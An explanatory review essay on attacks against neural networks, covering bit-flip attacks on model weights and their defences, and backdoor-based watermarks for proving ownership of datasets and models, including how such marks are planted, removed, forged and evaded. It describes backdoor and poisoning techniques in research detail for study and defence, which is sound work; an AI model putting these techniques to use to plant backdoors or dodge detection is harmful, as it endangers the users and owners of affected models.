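Language models have made it more realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model, because many companies run models whose weights anyone can download. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who finds the vulnerable bits in a public copy and then changes the same bits in a deployed one, or in a vision-language model built on it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers private models, whose weights the attacker does not know.

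The fourth suggestion is to use the attack to measure robustness. The number of flips depends heavily on the network, as the two CIFAR-10 figures show, so it can be used to compare two ways of training the same network but is not very informative about a model on its own.

### Protecting the weights in memory

Dong and colleagues had no effective defence against their own attack. They recommended using only trusted models and monitoring them after deployment, and said their next step was to develop better defences. Two of them, Han Qiu and Tianwei Zhang, later worked on a defence, *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), without Xia. It starts from the observation that attacks depend on critical bits that make up less than 0.01% of the total, while flipping random bits rarely matters.

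ObfusBFA makes the attacker miss those bits by moving the model's weights to unpredictable positions each time the model loads. It inserts extra layers that pass on their input unchanged, or extra neurons whose weights are all zero, so the model's answers stay the same. On five networks, the success rate of the 2021 attack fell from 100% to between 0% and 2.7%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, and one CIFAR-10 model ran 6.6% slower.

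The defence was less reliable against T-BFA, an older attack that still succeeded 21.4% of the time on one network. Yan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and flips extra bits around each original position. With these extra flips, the 2021 attack still succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the defence's inventors again designed the test themselves. They didn't try the one-bit attack of 2023, though moving the weights should defeat it too, since the planned flip would land somewhere else.

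However, a random flip isn't always harmless. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model in each of 500 trials. The model failed badly in 26 trials, and the researchers traced some of these failures to a single bit. Each trial flipped far more bits than any of the targeted attacks would, so the result supports the idea behind ObfusBFA while showing that some risk remains.

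Other defences check the weights while the model is running. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues describe in their overview, computes a short checksum for each group of weights and detects bit flips that change it. NeuroPots plants decoy neurons to attract an attacker's flips and restores damaged weights from a clean copy in protected memory, which added 9.7% to the running time. Among the newest proposals, *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into the hardware, and *SANAI* (2026) hides error-correcting information in the weights.

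Such checks are better suited to detecting the 2023 attack than any inspection before deployment, because the released model does no harm until a bit changes. The user only needs to know that the weights in memory no longer match the ones that were loaded, not which picture the attacker chose. Xia worked on error-correcting codes before AI security, but the three papers on weights propose only attacks.

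## Backdoors as proof of ownership when data or models are stolen

A backdoor can also serve as evidence of ownership. A model that answers "0" whenever a black square appears in the corner has almost certainly learned to do so from data that pairs the two. An owner who deliberately adds this pairing to a dataset can therefore recognise models trained on it. Xia's group applied this idea first to datasets and then to models, and during that work came to doubt that a backdoor was an acceptable way to mark them.

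### Testing whether a model was trained on a marked dataset

Many public datasets are free for research but not for commercial use. A company that breaks this rule usually releases only its model, so the dataset's owner can't search the training data for copied images. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, proposed that owners poison their own datasets before releasing them. The owner adds a trigger to some of the images, 10% in the main experiments, and gives them the target label, just as an attacker would. The owner can later test a suspicious model using only its outputs.

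The owner takes images from outside the target class and submits each one twice, without the trigger and with it. Let P1 be the probability that the model assigns to the target label for the ordinary image, and P2 the probability for the marked one. The test compares two hypotheses about their averages:

innocent: P2 = P1 + τ

guilty: P2 > P1 + τ

The margin τ, set to 0.2 in the image experiments, protects innocent developers. Without it, a trigger that consistently raised the probability by just 0.001 would be enough for an accusation if the owner tested enough images.

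Suppose an owner tests five images, and the trigger raises the probability of the target label by 0.93, 0.85, 0.96, 0.50 and 0.96. The average increase is 0.84, which is 0.64 above the margin of 0.2. The standard error, which estimates how much this average would vary between sets of five images, is about 0.087. The excess is about 7.3 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009. This means that if the trigger raised the probability by only 0.2 on average, a result this extreme would occur about nine times in 10,000. It isn't the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence. With an innocent developer's model, the changes might be 0.01, −0.02, 0.00, 0.03 and −0.02, which average zero and give a p-value close to 1.

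Li and colleagues used 100 images per test. For models trained on marked versions of CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the average gap was between 0.72 and 0.99, and the p-values ranged from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁸¹. For models trained on clean data, the gap was almost zero and the p-value was 1. The method also worked on text and on graphs representing networks of people or posts.

The mark doesn't have to work every time. Let W be the share of marked images that the model assigns to the target label, m the number of images tested, and β an upper limit on P1. Li and colleagues prove that the test succeeds if

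√(m − 1) × (W − β − τ) > t × √(W − W²)

where t is a cut-off that depends on how strict the test is. With 100 images, a margin of 0.2, β of 0.05 and a significance level of 5%, t is 1.66, and W only has to be about 33%.

The test is weaker when a service returns only labels, without probabilities. The p-values for stolen ImageNet data then rose as high as 0.018. Li and colleagues advise owners to choose a target label near the middle of the numbered list of classes, because their test for this case ranks the label numbers and may otherwise miss a theft. Counting how often the target label appears would make more sense, since the numbering of classes is arbitrary.

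### Marks that do less harm

In the 2022 dataset paper, a mark is "harmless" if it barely lowers the model's accuracy. The image marks met this definition, lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points, though one graph model's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0%. But the definition ignores the backdoor itself, which anyone who discovers the trigger can use against every model trained on the dataset, including those of researchers who followed the rules. The group's other papers therefore use a stricter definition, under which a harmless mark adds no security risk.

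In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the risk by giving the marked images random labels. A model trained on them spreads its predictions across labels when an image contains the trigger, and the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 92.3% of the marked images, and the test detected the theft with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶. An attacker who learns the trigger can still make the model fail but can't choose which wrong label it gives. This is a modest improvement, since misclassifying a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label the model gives.

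In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) conclude that no backdoor mark can be truly harmless, because it works by making models misclassify images they would otherwise get right. Their mark instead teaches models to correctly classify some images that ordinary models get wrong. They search for an image transformation that confuses ordinary models without changing what the images show. They then make barely visible changes to some training images, keeping the correct labels, so that models trained on them also learn to recognise the transformed images. On CIFAR-10, marked models classified about 90% of the transformed images correctly, compared with 13% for clean models.

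Guo and colleagues measure harm as the share of the images used for verification that the marked model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, this share was 0.10 for their method, 0.85 for the untargeted watermark and 1.00 for BadNets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, their method's score rose to 0.42, but clean models got about 94% of the same images wrong. The measure covers only the images used for verification, so a low score doesn't rule out other risks.

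Guo has since returned to backdoors. Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, protect chest X-rays with a mark that makes a model report a chosen finding in scans that don't show it. Their test flagged a model trained on the marked scans (p = 10⁻⁵³) and did not flag one trained without them (p = 0.41). But the mark also raised the second model's probability for the chosen finding by 0.26 on average, which is more than the 0.2 margin in the 2022 paper. The choice of margin could therefore decide whether an innocent developer is accused.

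### Four kinds of model theft

A thief who wants a finished model may never touch its training data. In *MOVE*, Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of theft by what the thief can access:

| The thief has | How the thief obtains a copy |
|---|---|
| Everything | Copies the model's files and uses them |
| The training data and the model's answers | Trains a new model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation |
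| The model's files but no training data | Fine-tunes the model on other data, or distils it using artificial images |
| Only the model's answers | Has the model label new images and trains a substitute on them |

Li and colleagues consider query-only theft the most threatening kind. American companies such as OpenAI have accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of distilling their models in a similar way, by training on those models' answers.

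### Why MOVE avoids backdoors

Li and colleagues argue that ownership verification is practical only if it is both effective and harmless. To be effective, it must recognise a stolen model however the thief obtained it.

Xia's group considers backdoor marks an unreliable and unsafe way to prove ownership. They marked a model with BadNets and then stole it by distillation with artificial images. The trigger worked on 100% of images in the original model but only 3.84% in the copy. The copy's benign accuracy was also much lower, at 70.17% against 85.49%. Even when the mark survives, an attacker who finds the trigger can exploit it.

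The main alternative was dataset inference, a method by Maini and colleagues that needs no mark. It measures how much an image must change before the model assigns it to another class, and uses these distances to look for traces of the owner's private training data. To test it, Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half and trained different types of network on the two halves. The networks shared no training images, but dataset inference flagged them as stolen from one another in all three comparisons, with p-values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷.

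This test is harder for dataset inference than most real cases, because two halves of one dataset are usually more alike than two companies' private data. But rivals often do collect similar data, and a method that treats similarity as theft could lead to false accusations against them. Li and colleagues conclude that the owner should add a feature that ordinary training data doesn't contain, without teaching the model any wrong answers.

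### How MOVE works and how well it did

The owner first uses a style-transfer program to make 10% of the training images look like oil paintings, and keeps their correct labels. A painted cat is still labelled "cat", so the model learns something about the painting style without linking it to a particular class.

The painting style has little effect on the model's answers, so the owner trains a small model, called a meta-classifier, to detect it. The meta-classifier learns to tell the marked model from a clean one that the owner has trained on the original images. If the owner can open the suspicious model's files, the meta-classifier uses the signs of the gradients for painted images, which show whether each weight would need to go up or down. If the owner can only send queries, it uses the differences in predicted probabilities between an original image and five painted versions, four of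 them flipped or shifted.

Finally, a hypothesis test checks whether the meta-classifier recognises the marked model's traces in the suspicious model significantly more often than in the clean one. Li and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of theft. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with access to the files:

| Suspicious model | BadNets mark | Dataset inference | MOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
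| Direct copy | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Distillation with the training data | 0.32 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Distillation with artificial images | 0.22 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.28 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Substitute trained on labels | 0.20 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Substitute trained on probabilities | 0.23 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent model | 0.33 | 10⁻³¹ | 1.00 |

The BadNets watermark detected only the direct copy. Dataset inference gave stronger evidence of theft against the innocent model than against any of the stolen ones. MOVE classified every model correctly, both in these tests and in those that relied on queries alone. It hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 82.4% to 80.4% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The evidence was weaker when a model was stolen from a stolen copy, and in the hardest case the p-value rose to the threshold of 0.01.

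A competitor's independently trained model might also appear stolen if it had been trained on paintings, and one independent model per dataset is too few to show how often that would happen.

MOVE also needs the suspicious model's probabilities, which a thief can withhold. Li and colleagues say that theft cannot be detected from labels alone under their definition of harmlessness, because a harmless mark leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. That follows, but *Domain Watermark* suggests that the definition is too narrow. If a model correctly labels 90% of a set of images and other models correctly label only 13%, it is easy to recognise from its labels, and its extra answers are all correct.

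### Removing a backdoor also removes the mark

Defences against backdoors can also work against an owner's trigger. The dataset paper tested three of them. In the first, the thief retrained the model's last layers on a tenth of the clean data. This did the most damage on ImageNet, but even there the mark still worked on over 60% of the images, well above the 33% needed in the calculation above. Pruning could weaken the mark, but it also ruined the model's accuracy. Anti-backdoor learning picked out the marked images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the marked texts and graphs.

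The results for fine-tuning look better than those in *MOVE*, where the BadNets mark didn't survive it. But the thief in *MOVE* fine-tuned the model more heavily, on 500,000 other images, so a mark that survives light fine-tuning may not survive that much.

ASD, the group's defence for people who train on suspicious data, is a more serious threat to dataset owners. If it suppresses an owner's mark as well as it suppressed attackers' triggers, a thief can evade the ownership test with little loss of accuracy. Better tools for removing attackers' backdoors therefore also help thieves remove owners' marks. Xia co-authored both papers.

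MOVE avoids part of this conflict because its painted images have correct labels and no fixed trigger. Methods that reconstruct a trigger found only meaningless patterns, and the test that lays other pictures over a suspicious image was much worse at detecting painted images than BadNets images. MOVE still recognised stolen models after the thief fine-tuned them on up to 20% of the clean training data.

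### Where MOVE fails

Developers now often fine-tune a large pre-trained model for their own task. In *Holmes*, Linghui Zhu, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that MOVE can fail completely on these fine-tuned models. Zhu and Li had both worked on *MOVE*, so the group was correcting its own claim.

The team trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with painted images, and fine-tuned another that was pretrained on ImageNet. MOVE recognised a direct copy of the first with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵. It failed to recognise a direct copy of the second, with a p-value of 0.55, even though direct copying is the easiest kind of theft to detect. The fine-tuned model had never properly learned the painting style, and classified only 17.5% of the painted images correctly, compared with 88.2% for the model trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that what a model has already learned interferes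 with learning the new feature.

MOVE did somewhat better on CLIP, a large pre-trained model that connects images and text. It recognised direct and fine-tuned copies, but on CIFAR-10 it missed both kinds of distillation and the substitute trained on labels. Even for the direct copy, the score differed from the comparison score by only about 0.0001, which would be too small to pass a test with a margin of 0.2.

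*Holmes* leaves the owner's model unmarked. The owner poisons the 10% of training images that the model learned best, then retrains a private copy of the model. This disrupts what the copy learned about those images but preserves its general ability. The owner also trains a second private model without the best-learned half of the images. A meta-classifier is then trained to distinguish the owner's model from this second model by comparing each one's outputs with those of the poisoned copy. Only the owner uses the poisoned copy, so its backdoor puts no customers at risk.

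This method detected all six kinds of theft on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it did not flag the independent models, which had p-values of 0.20 and 0.99. But when the team poisoned 20% of the images instead of 10%, the p-value for the independent CIFAR-10 model fell to 0.04, which is above their threshold of 0.01 but below the 0.05 that *X-Mark* uses.

### Counterfeit marks and false accusations

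An ownership test can also give the right result without settling a dispute. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes neither Xia nor Yiming Li, describes how a thief might respond to an accusation. The thief first searches the published dataset for marked images. The team's detector identified these with 90.2% accuracy for BadNets and at least 99.1% for five other marks. The thief then trains a generator to produce a pattern that looks different but has the same effect on the stolen model.

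The forged marks passed the test about as well as the originals. In one case on CIFAR-10, both had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷³. With one faint mark on ImageNet, the forgery worked on 86.9% of images and the original on 81.0%. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that any test based only on a model's behaviour is open to forgery, but the experiments are stronger evidence because the proof assumes that the thief has already found an equivalent pattern.

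A forged mark doesn't show that the thief is innocent. Only the owner's pattern appears in the published dataset, which a court could check. But the thief could claim that the forged pattern came from private data, and the owner might be unable to prove which mark came first. Li and colleagues recommend registering a cryptographic fingerprint of the mark with a trusted timestamping service or on a blockchain before releasing the data. This would counter their attack at little cost.

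Registration would also protect innocent developers. The group's experiments with large patches showed that some patterns push a model towards a chosen label even when nobody has planted a backdoor. A dishonest accuser could search for such a pattern in a rival's model and claim to have planted it earlier as a mark. A fair test should require the accuser to have registered the mark before the rival released the model, and check that the mark has no effect on other models that can't have used the data.

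The detector's accuracy may worry owners more than the forgeries do. *Forging the Unforgeable* assumes that the thief learns about the mark only after being accused. A thief who ran the same detector before training could delete most of the marked images and might never be accused.

### A register of commercial models

In *MOVE*, Li and colleagues propose that an official institute settle ownership disputes. Companies would register every commercial model under a short identifier calculated from its files, such as an MD5 code. An owner who suspected theft would first test the suspect model by querying it. The institute could then require the accused company to hand over the registered files, and institute staff would run the more informative test on them.

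The identifier is meant to stop the company from handing over a different model. MD5 is a poor choice because researchers have known since the 2000s how to construct two different files with the same MD5 code. A company could prepare in advance a legitimate model with the same code as the stolen one. A newer function such as SHA-256 would solve that problem, but the institute would still have to check that the registered model is the one serving customers, for instance by comparing the two models' answers.

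The register can't find stolen models by itself, because changing a single weight produces an unrelated code, so somebody has to suspect a model and test it. If the institute tested 1,000 innocent models at MOVE's threshold of 0.01, it should expect about ten false accusations even if the test worked as intended, so it would need a stricter threshold or further evidence. The test on files also requires the two models to have the same architecture. If they don't, the owner has to train a new marked model with the suspicious model's architecture, which takes little compute for CIFAR-10 but could take a lot for a large commercial model.

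The proposal would be more useful if the institute also registered marks and the dates on which owners deposited them, since a register of models alone doesn't protect against forged marks. The institute would also need legal power over the accused company. A company in another country could refuse to hand over its files, leaving the owner with only the query-based test, which the company could block by returning labels without probabilities.
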